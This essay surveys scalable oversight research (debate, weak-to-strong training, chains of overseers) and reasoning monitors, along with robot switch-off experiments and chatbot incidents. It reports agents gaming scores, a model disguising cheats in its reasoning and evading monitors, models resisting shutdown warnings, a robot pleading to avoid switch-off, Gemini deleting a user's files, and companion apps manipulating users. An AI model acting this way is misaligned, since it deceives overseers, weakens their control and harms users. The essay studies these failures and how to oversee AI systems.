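In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is more convincing. Suppose one system claims that the tax return is correct and the other disagrees. The second system has to say where the mistake is, perhaps in line 31. They argue about that line until the dispute comes down to whether one receipt is for $40 or $400, which the owner can check even though she can't check the whole return.

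According to *The Oversight Game*, Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect debaters can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, even if the judge has time only for quick checks. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an impractical amount of time, such as who wins from a given position in many board games. Real debaters make mistakes, though, and many real disputes can't be settled by checking one piece of evidence, such as a receipt.

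In *assisted evaluation*, other models help the judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) mentions that models can help by criticising the work or by breaking a problem into simpler ones. For the tax return, one assistant might compare each receipt with its entry while another checks whether each expense is deductible. Recursive versions repeat the process. The owner trains assistants on small jobs that she can judge herself, then uses them to judge bigger jobs, including the work of more capable assistants. This works only if the task can be divided into parts, and a mistake that she misses early on can affect every later judgement.

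In *weak-to-strong training*, developers train the strong system on judgements they know are flawed, without trying to improve the judge. They hope the system learns what the judge was trying to reward without learning the mistakes. A pupil who reads a lot can learn to spell from a teacher who makes spelling mistakes, because the pupil has already seen most of the words in books.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

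Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, couldn't test people against a superhuman model because none existed. They used a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the superhuman one. For each task they did three things:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels.
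3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (large model with flawed labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model).

If the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the small model's flawed labels, the large model has recovered 15 of a possible 30 percentage points. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one.

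When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, simple training typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Encouraging GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of judgement developers use to train assistants. No method worked consistently across settings. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

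"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also describes two ways in which its experiment may have been too easy. First, GPT-4's pretraining text included examples of people doing these tasks well. A superhuman skill might be harder to bring out because there would be no such examples. Second, GPT-4 may have learned little about how small models make mistakes, whereas a future system will probably have learned a great deal about people. A robot trained on its owner's ratings could learn to predict those ratings, including the extra mark she gives whenever it looks sorry, instead of learning to do good work.

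Later theoretical work supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors and finds that the weak teacher is one of the main limits. The teacher must be fairly accurate, and its confidence must match its accuracy. Training the strong model for too long on the teacher's labels also makes it learn the teacher's mistakes.

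Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

This doesn't mean weak-to-strong training is nearly solved. The teacher had about half a billion adjustable numbers and the student about four billion, so both were tiny by current standards. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly. The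 agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and kept finding new ones after the researchers fixed the earlier ones.

### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Overseeing a slightly stronger system is much easier than overseeing a far stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much easier by having language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, tries to keep control or find the truth, and the other, the Houdini, tries to get past it.

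They expressed strength as chess-style Elo ratings. A Guard with rating G has the following chance of beating a Houdini with rating H:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the Guard is 400 points weaker, the exponent is 1 and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. This is the baseline for a game that favours neither side and in which general ability translates fully into skill at the game. If the Guard's chance is much higher than 9%, something about the game favours oversight.

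Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They then used the results of each game to calculate two more ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one is more intelligent.

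| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate, 51.7%, is far higher than in the other games but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The villagers in Mafia do somewhat better than the 9% baseline, and the results in the other two games are close to it.

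These percentages come from curves fitted to the results, not from counts of wins. They also assume that people use the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, where each model checks a slightly stronger one, starting with a trusted model. The chain fails if any step fails. In an even contest, splitting the 400-point gap into two steps of 200 gives the Guard a 24% chance at each step and a 6% chance of passing both, so a single step is better. If the rules give the Guard a head start worth 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two smaller steps each succeed 76% of the time and together succeed 58% of the time. A chain of overseers therefore helps only when the overseer already has an advantage.

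The slopes of the curves are more encouraging for debate than the 51.7% figure. On one set of questions, better judges reached better verdicts, while better debaters gained nothing because each faced an equally skilled opponent. On another set, BoolQ, better judges didn't do much better either. In Backdoor Code, unlike in debate, greater intelligence helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mostly because smarter models were better at making harmful changes that worked, not at hiding them.

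The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, so the results don't show how often a model would choose to deceive. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story also might not be able to carry out its plan. Still, the general pattern agrees with 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues, who found, according to *The Oversight Game*, that weak models can judge strong ones under some conditions but fail when the gap becomes too large.

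Even if people had a good chance of controlling each generation of machines, their chance of staying in control could fall over time, because they would have to oversee one generation after another. If each generation had a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after seven generations, according to the formula that Engels and colleagues give.

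### When debate helps the judge

Experiments from 2026 help explain why debate only sometimes works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weak judges on coding and logic problems, where a program can establish the right answer. A strong model proposed a solution and a critic attacked it. The judge did better with this setup than with a single adviser only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of taking it on trust.

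In two pairings of models, debate made no difference. The critics were about as good as the judges, and the judges checked the work much less often once a critic was involved, as if they trusted the critic because it sounded confident. Further rounds of argument didn't measurably help. A single independent criticism gave most of the benefit, which makes the method cheaper to run but less like the long debates in the original theory.

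A weak judge may also do better if the two AI systems try to settle their differences instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this gave the weakest judges an average gain of 6.3% over debate. Stronger judges did worse with it, by 3.7% and 2.8%, probably because they could learn from the conflict. These figures come from one pair of AI systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old.

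People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate helped them correct their judgements, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear about 7% of the time if debate had no effect.

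If this difference between people and models holds up, success with human judges is weak evidence that a model can replace them in a chain of overseers. Engineers hope to use models as judges because people are slow and expensive.

### AI systems that correct other AI systems

Anthropic has had AI systems do the research on correcting other models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in smaller models. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, received a score and started again.

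The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. That comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result for each problem was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, and none of those attempts were included in the reported results.

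In most of these experiments, the stronger model corrected the weaker ones, but one early test reversed the roles. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than itself, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and produced a model that scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

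This is direct evidence that a weaker system can improve a stronger one, but the gap between them was tiny and the unfinished model had already received some training on good behaviour. The weaker model also had an automated score to aim for. A household robot's owner has a harder problem when no test exists for what the robot is doing wrong. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to work that is hard to judge.

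*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is where automated research is most likely to mislead people. Even if the AI agents doing the research don't sabotage it, they could produce safety work that looks convincing but contains mistakes that neither they nor the people checking it notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe, whereas if they had found no solution, they would know not to rely on one.

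### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer that can't judge a system's answer may still learn something from how the system reached it. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A weaker model can read this text and flag signs of misconduct, much as an examiner can spot cheating in a student's working without being able to solve the problem herself.

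In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder with its most capable released model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored both Astra and Sol itself. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could read only the reasoning, and also when it could read everything. It did better on Astra when it could see only actions and answers, although in some tests this reflected flaws in the evaluation.

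Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but some remained. In a test built around patients' opinions, OpenAI changed the questions in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave other grounds for them in its written reasoning. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more open about getting around a rule.

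Astra can also solve longer maths problems than Sol without writing down any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

Astra also has much more control over what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI told models to reason in a certain way, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra to identify a historical official but to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust floating in a quiet room, then gave the right answer.

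Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that needs a lot of written reasoning should still leave evidence. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol does. But if later models lose as much transparency again, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its present monitors can detect misconduct.

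OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what the reasoning looked like, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture weren't responsible. Outside experts are still worried about the architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their activity through the same layers several times and so can do more work between one written word and the next. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take this further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

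### Calm text and emotional pleas

Less readable reasoning is a particular problem if a machine has emotion-like drives, because calm writing can hide them. When researchers increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's desperation and it cheated, its writing sometimes stayed composed. A model with Astra's control over its reasoning could presumably write calmly on request. OpenAI is looking into monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. These could include emotion readings, but they also have gaps.

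Actions are harder to disguise with a change of tone. If a robot ruins a shirt and hides it in a cupboard, the shirt is still there however calm the robot sounds. But actions don't always reveal a motive. OpenAI notes that a monitor shown only a model's actions can't easily tell whether the model failed on purpose or couldn't do the task.

A judge can also make a mistake because a machine's display of emotion moves her. She might rate a machine more kindly when it asks for the rating itself, or warm to a robot that apologises but works slowly, as people did in the experiments that Picard and Li and colleagues describe. Developers who trained a robot on such ratings could end up with one that apologises more and works more slowly.

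The harm might not be obvious from the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose an owner judges 100 faulty jobs and 100 sound ones, and is right about 80 of each. The robot then learns to plead whenever she complains, and talks her out of a fifth of her complaints.

| | Without pleas | With pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty jobs she catches | 80 | 64 |
| Sound jobs she wrongly complains about | 20 | 16 |
| Share of all her verdicts that are right | 80% | 74% |

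The overseer's accuracy falls by only six points, but she misses 36 faulty jobs instead of 20. If the robot does mostly sound work, her accuracy could improve, because the pleas also lead her to drop unfair complaints. Anyone testing whether a judge is easily swayed should therefore count missed faults separately from overall accuracy.

Debate offers some protection, since an opponent can point out that the robot's distress has nothing to do with whether its work is faulty. Engels and colleagues found that more capable debaters didn't gain an advantage over the judge, but warned that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true. For example, a debater defending the robot can describe how frightened it is of being corrected, while the opponent can only point to a ruined shirt. They also warned that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. If both debaters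 were averse to being switched off, neither would have much reason to argue for switching off a robot like themselves, and asking them to resolve their disagreements would only produce a more convincing consensus.

A plea is also hard to check. The judges who benefited from debate on coding and logic problems treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. An owner can look in the cupboard for the shirt, but she has no similar way to verify that the robot is afraid. She could disregard its fear as evidence about the shirt and consider separately whether the fear should affect what she does next.

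Replacing a human judge with an AI wouldn't necessarily help. Emotion vectors can change a model's stated preferences, so a plea might affect an AI judge's verdict too. Anthropic's steering experiments didn't have the model judge another system's work, but researchers could test this by giving the same judge two versions of a debate that differ only in whether one side pleads. Roboticists have tried something similar with people by asking them to switch off a robot that objects.

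## Experiments with people asked to switch a robot off

An off switch protects people only if somebody presses it. In two laboratory experiments, about a third of the participants who heard a robot say it was afraid of being switched off left it running, at least at first. The robots felt no fear; a hidden experimenter controlled what they said. Nothing in the machines resisted being switched off, so the experiments test how a display of emotion alone affects the person at the switch.

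In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues told participants, nearly all of them students, that they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each of the 85 people in the final sample spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. Nao was sociable with some of them. If someone preferred pizza to pasta, it said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. It just recorded the other participants' answers and moved on.

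A voice over the loudspeakers then told each participant that saving the data would take some time and they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao either stayed silent or begged them not to, saying it was scared it would never get light again.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Because the group was small, the true rate among similar students who hear the objection could plausibly be between about 19% and 45%, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. Conversation style had no significant effect on the choice. Electronics360 reports that eight of the 13 had talked with the machinelike robot and five with the sociable one.

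Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people hesitated before first trying to switch the robot off, leaving out those who never tried.

| Conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Machinelike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest when a sociable robot objected to being switched off, but people hesitated longest when a machinelike robot objected. The researchers suggest that after ten minutes with a machinelike robot, people needed time to make sense of its sudden expression of fear. They think people who had heard the sociable robot talk about pizza and birthdays were already used to such remarks.

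This is plausible, but the published averages imply that the 14.4-second figure came from only 14 people, and their times varied enormously. Two people who waited 50 seconds each would account for about half of the group's total.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice. Two were curious whether it would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Some gave more than one reason.

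Many participants also had trouble with the off button, which they had to hold down for the right length of time. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, although the experimenter had shown them how. Eleven needed help. For an owner in a hurry, such a button could be a bigger obstacle than anything the robot says.

### A robot about to lose its memory

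In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had earlier tested whether people hesitate longer before switching off a clever or friendly robot. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable cat's face. The robot was on their side and suggested colours, giving some people good suggestions and others bad ones. It either asked politely whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

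Participants learned from the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When they were told to do so, every version of the robot begged to stay on. They switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech, as happens to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, every participant switched the robot off. The researchers report that participants were free to leave it on and that nobody pressed them further after the first instruction, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says an observing scientist forced them to switch it off. Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the clever robot when it was agreeable and 15.3 seconds when it was disagreeable. For the robot that gave bad advice, the averages were 17.7 and 11.8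 seconds, respectively.

Bartneck and colleagues urge great caution about these results. They had to exclude 11 of their 49 participants, seven of them because a software error had given them the same game over and over. That left eight people for each clever robot and 11 for each stupid one. The effect of intelligence only just reached statistical significance. Because the robot begged every time, the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

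The times also aren't comparable with those for Nao. Bartneck and colleagues measured from the order until the dial reached "off", which included time the robot spent begging, whereas Horstmann and colleagues started timing after Nao had finished objecting.

In these experiments, the robot that gave bad advice comes closest to a machine that has made mistakes. People switched it off sooner than the clever one, although both begged. Its manners may have delayed this, but a gap of six seconds between two groups of 11 could easily be due to chance. Neither this result nor Li and colleagues' result with an apologetic robot settles whether an apology would make an owner slower to stop a robot that had just ruined something.

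### When the instruction is explicit

Horstmann's participants did not disobey anyone by leaving the robot on. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 Hungarian students before the task began to switch Nao off at the end, so leaving it on meant disobeying an instruction. When a student was about to switch it off, Nao asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

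Thirty-five of the 106 people didn't switch Nao off when clearly told to. That number includes people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, so it isn't clearly a replication of the 30% in the German experiment. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured them that switching Nao off was safe and wouldn't harm it. The description of the procedure indicates that everyone then switched it off.

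This may also explain why Bartneck's participants, who were alone with the robot, all complied. Somebody who hesitated for 30 seconds and then turned the dial counted as having switched it off, while a student in Hungary who hesitated and then asked for advice counted as having left it on. Together, the two experiments suggest that a plea usually delays people with clear orders rather than making them refuse for good.

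Őrsi and colleagues mainly tested whether a person's rank relative to the robot affects the decision to switch it off. Some students and the robot guided each other across a board of tiles as equals, some students supervised the robot, and the rest only gave the robot a description of a route. The researchers expected equals to leave the robot on more often than supervisors. 13 of 38 equals, 10 of 35 supervisors and 12 of 33 students in the third group left it on, and the differences were not significant. Supervisors who switched the robot off did so faster, and those who left it on took longer to decide.

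The results on attitudes are mixed. In a direct comparison, students who switched Nao off and those who didn't showed no difference in general hostility to robots. Hostility did make switching off more likely in a statistical model that also included comfort and tension, but Őrsi and colleagues chose that model after trying several others, and it explained only about a tenth of the variation. In the same model, students who felt more tense after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. Horstmann and colleagues found that people with very negative attitudes to robots took about as long to press the button whether or not the robot objected.

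### Goodbyes to a chatbot

The Nao and iCat robots spoke scripted lines. A household robot that runs on a language model could respond to each of its owner's reasons for switching it off and remind her of experiences they had shared. The closest evidence about such robots comes from people trying to end conversations with chatbots.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sorts 1,200 responses from companion apps, 200 from each of six apps, into six tactics. The apps were responding to a GPT model that played the user, chatted for four replies and then said goodbye. Some responses implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, while others ignored the goodbye or implied that the user needed the chatbot's permission to go.

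According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), five of the six companies' apps used tactics to keep users talking after they said goodbye. When the researchers tested these tactics on people, all six tactics kept users in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. Futurism reports that the research involved 3,300 participants and that the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

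The fact that users stayed longer doesn't show that they were unable to leave. Some participants reported anger, and an angry reply would also count as an extra message. Closing an app also doesn't end the chatbot's existence, so users have less reason to feel guilty. But commercial products used these tactics, which makes it harder to dismiss Nao's plea as something only a psychologist would program. Only one app, Flourish, showed no sign of manipulation, so a company can evidently build a companion without it.

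### Why people hesitate

Horstmann and colleagues start from the *media equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines that talk or respond. The students in Picard's account did this when they rated a computer more kindly if they gave the rating on that same computer. The only human equivalents of switching off a robot are killing someone or putting them to sleep, so the theory predicts that people will be reluctant to switch off a robot they have just been talking to.

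A general habit of treating machines socially doesn't by itself explain who left Nao on. Forty-one of the 42 people who heard no objection switched it off, and many of them had just had a friendly chat with it. The habit may still be necessary for the plea to work, and people might not pity a toaster that played the same recording. Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with an ordinary device, but neither they nor Őrsi and colleagues included one.

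The reasons people gave are consistent with both empathy and respect for the robot's stated wish. The experiments can't separate the two, because the robot always expressed a wish and a fear together. An experimenter could test them separately by having one robot say "Please leave me on" in a flat voice and another say that it is frightened but that the person should go ahead. If people mostly left the first robot on, the wish would matter more, and designers could not overcome people's reluctance just by removing emotional language.

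Surprise explains the delays better than the refusals. It is consistent with the long pause with the machinelike robot, and about half of the Hungarian students said in interviews that they were surprised. Only one person in the German experiment gave surprise as a reason for leaving Nao on. An experiment in which the robot suddenly recited a poem when someone reached for the switch would show how much of the delay comes from surprise alone.

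People may also hesitate because they are unsure what they are supposed to do. When asked whether the loudspeaker announcement was a request or a free choice, Horstmann's participants gave an average answer almost exactly in the middle. Similar uncertainty may explain why some language models kept working after a shutdown warning, since their resistance disappeared when researchers explained how to comply. The experimenter seems to have reduced this uncertainty for the hesitant Hungarian students by reassuring them, although hearing that the robot would come to no harm could also have relieved their pity.

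### What a plea costs the owner

The off-switch game assumed that the owner presses the switch whenever she should. In the copper-pan example, there is a 40% chance that scrubbing would do 50 units of harm, and waiting for her decision is worth 30 because she always stops the robot when scrubbing would do harm. If she instead gives in to a plea in 30% of the harmful cases and lets the robot scrub, the value of waiting falls by 0.4 × 0.3 × 50 = 6, to 24.

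The 30% figure is an illustration. It happens to match the share of people who left Nao on, but none of them was deciding whether to allow harm.

If the robot knows that its owner gives in, it also has less reason to wait, because the advantage of waiting over scrubbing without permission (worth 10) shrinks from 20 to 14. If it assumes that she never gives in, it still expects 30 from waiting. It waits in both cases, and the limit on its aversion to being off stays at 50, as it does for any owner whose only mistake is failing to press the switch. An engineer who checked only whether the robot waits for permission would miss that the switch had lost 30% of its value to the owner.

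With the same numbers, a robot that fully shares its owner's interests but can't act without her permission would plead on purpose if its aversion to being switched off were above 50. At an aversion of 60, waiting silently is worth 30 − 0.4 × 60 = 6 to the robot. Pleading lowers its chance of being switched off from 40% to 28% and is worth 24 − 0.28 × 60 = 7.2, so it pleads. Below 50, it does better to keep quiet and let her decide. Blocking a robot's way round the switch could therefore lead it to plead instead of disobeying.

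Delay is a problem even when the owner does press the switch. People took about ten seconds longer to switch off the machinelike robot when it objected. In that time, an arm limited to ten centimetres a second could move another metre.

### Operators, danger and design

Leaving Nao on was sensible, because the robot was harmless and nobody needed it off. In Horstmann's German experiment, nobody had asked the students to switch it off. They might have done so at once if it had been holding a knife. They also knew that cameras were recording them, and people may behave differently at home.

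People could be more reluctant to switch a robot off outside the laboratory. Participants had only ten minutes to become attached to Nao, while the users whose protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, as The Decoder reports, could have had months. Nao also made only one short plea, and its claim to fear the dark wasn't very convincing just after it had been recording pizza preferences.

These experiments are also weak evidence about how trained operators would behave. Almost all the participants were students or other people connected with a university, and each participant switched the robot off only once. Someone who shuts down 20 warehouse robots every evening would probably stop noticing what they say. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that teaching people how robots work would make them less likely to see intentions in one, but they haven't tested this. Knowing that a robot is a machine may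 not be enough to stop people from seeing intentions in it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students switched off an industrial arm with no face or voice, and all of them described its movement in terms that suit a living thing.

Practice and clear authority seem more likely than information to get people to switch a robot off. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum, even though they felt sorry for the robot. This suggests that an operator with a firm rule, or a supervisor on the phone, would press the switch despite the robot's plea. But such an operator might also press it when she ought to stop and think.

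How a robot shuts down can change how people feel about it. Oberlender and Erel tested a robotic arm that either lost all power at once and collapsed, or slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Of the 20 people who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, mostly as dying. Only three of the 20 who saw the folding described it negatively, and most of the others said the arm was going to sleep or returning to its place.

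A gentle shutdown might therefore make people more willing to use the switch next time. It might also make them less willing, because people found the folding arm more likeable and more intelligent, and Bartneck's participants hesitated longest over a robot that was both intelligent and agreeable. Oberlender and Erel didn't measure hesitation, and nobody had to switch the arm off twice. Folding would also delay the shutdown in an emergency. A robot could have one button for routine shutdowns and another that cuts the power immediately, and the second should work no matter how long someone holds it down.

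Designers could also silence the robot as soon as its owner touches the switch, but then it couldn't warn her that it was holding a pan of hot oil. A better rule might let it report facts she can check but not its feelings. If the robot does have an aversion to being off, she still needs to know, so it could log the complaint for her to read after she has switched it off.

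## What deployed systems have shown

Companies have had to correct chatbots that produced angry or self-loathing text, withdraw products that customers loved, and halt agents that attacked other people's computers. These cases involve real users, money and damage, which the experiments with Nao and iCat did not. But the evidence is mostly screenshots, press reports and company statements, which seldom show how often something happened or what would have happened otherwise.

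### Chatbots that lost their temper

Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). Users soon shared strange conversations. Fortune (2023) relayed a Washington Post report that the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a journalist. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup on the education site DeepLearning.AI, says the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and told him that he and his wife didn't love each other. It also told a Verge reporter that it had watched its developers through their webcams.

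Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports two explanations from Microsoft. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could lose track of what it was trying to answer. It also tended to copy the tone of the user's messages, so a hostile or intimate conversation could lead to a hostile or intimate reply. About a week and a half into the public trial, Microsoft limited users to five messages per session.

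The limit was a sensible repair, but it doesn't confirm the explanation. If Bing had an emotion-like drive that grew stronger over a long conversation, stopping after five messages would have interrupted that too. In Bostrom's terms, this was capability control, because Microsoft removed the opportunities for bad behaviour without changing the model's tendencies. Users lost long, useful conversations as well as disturbing ones.

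Reporters saw only what the chatbot wrote, so their accounts can't establish whether any internal state lay behind it. The claim about the webcams isn't evidence of spying either. Users could end a conversation by closing the window, and nothing in these reports suggests the chatbot could prevent that.

Between June and early August 2025, users reported self-loathing replies from Google's Gemini (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1173*). PC Gamer (2025) describes a session in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming bug. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix.

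A loop explains the 86 repetitions but not why the repeated sentence was an insult rather than, say, a line of code. Gemini may have learned from human writing how people talk after repeated failure, and the loop may then have kept it repeating the insult. Something like the desperation signal in Mythos Preview may also have contributed. Google could investigate by reading Gemini's internal activity in the same kind of session.

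In at least one case, Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted all the code files it had created. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes the case and a screenshot of the message from June.

Losing the files was the serious problem for the user, and the self-reproach gave some warning of it. A fix that removed only the self-reproach would leave users with the same risk and less warning. Kilpatrick didn't say in his post whether Google was also fixing the deletions, and PC Gamer noted that he hadn't followed up. It's also unclear how common either problem was, because people share the most extreme sessions rather than the uneventful ones.

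### Products that people didn't want to lose

Jibo was a foot-tall home robot with a round screen for a face. Cynthia Breazeal, who built Kismet, founded the company that made it. The company raised $73 million in venture capital but failed, and the investment firm SQN Venture Partners bought its assets in late 2018, according to The Robot Report.

Christal White, a marketing director in Texas, had owned a Jibo for more than two years when it announced that its servers would shut down. It had been interrupting her conference calls, and she and her husband had talked about moving it to the guest bedroom. "My heart broke," she said in an article carried by TRT World. She compared the robot to an annoying dog that she realised she had loved all along.

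White's attachment couldn't keep Jibo working because SQN controlled the servers. An owner's essay that Zeus News republished as *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* says the firm kept the servers running for months after the purchase, "perhaps out of kindness or obligation", although updates stopped and the servers began to malfunction.

A household robot could depend on a company in the same way. Its owner might be unable to keep it running, or might find it hard to switch off, while employees who had never met it could end its service remotely. They would be less likely than the owner to feel sorry for it, but also less likely to notice if it started hiding its mistakes, such as ruined shirts.

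Jibo's farewell message thanked people for having it around and said it had "really enjoyed our time together". It didn't ask them to save it, though its makers could have written such a plea and perhaps included the investment firm's address.

Customers had more influence over OpenAI. In August 2025, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

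That percentage may understate how much people wanted to keep GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its figure covers only those subscribers. If one user in 20 could select the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT for about six more months because users protested its removal. The model didn't have to resist, because people argued for it. But their reasons included convenience as well as affection, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two. There was also no emergency, and a company might still refuse to restore a popular product if it were dangerous.

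This was also not a complete shutdown. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the models would remain available to developers through the company's programming interface. An engineer who needed to stop a dangerous model would have to cut off that access too.

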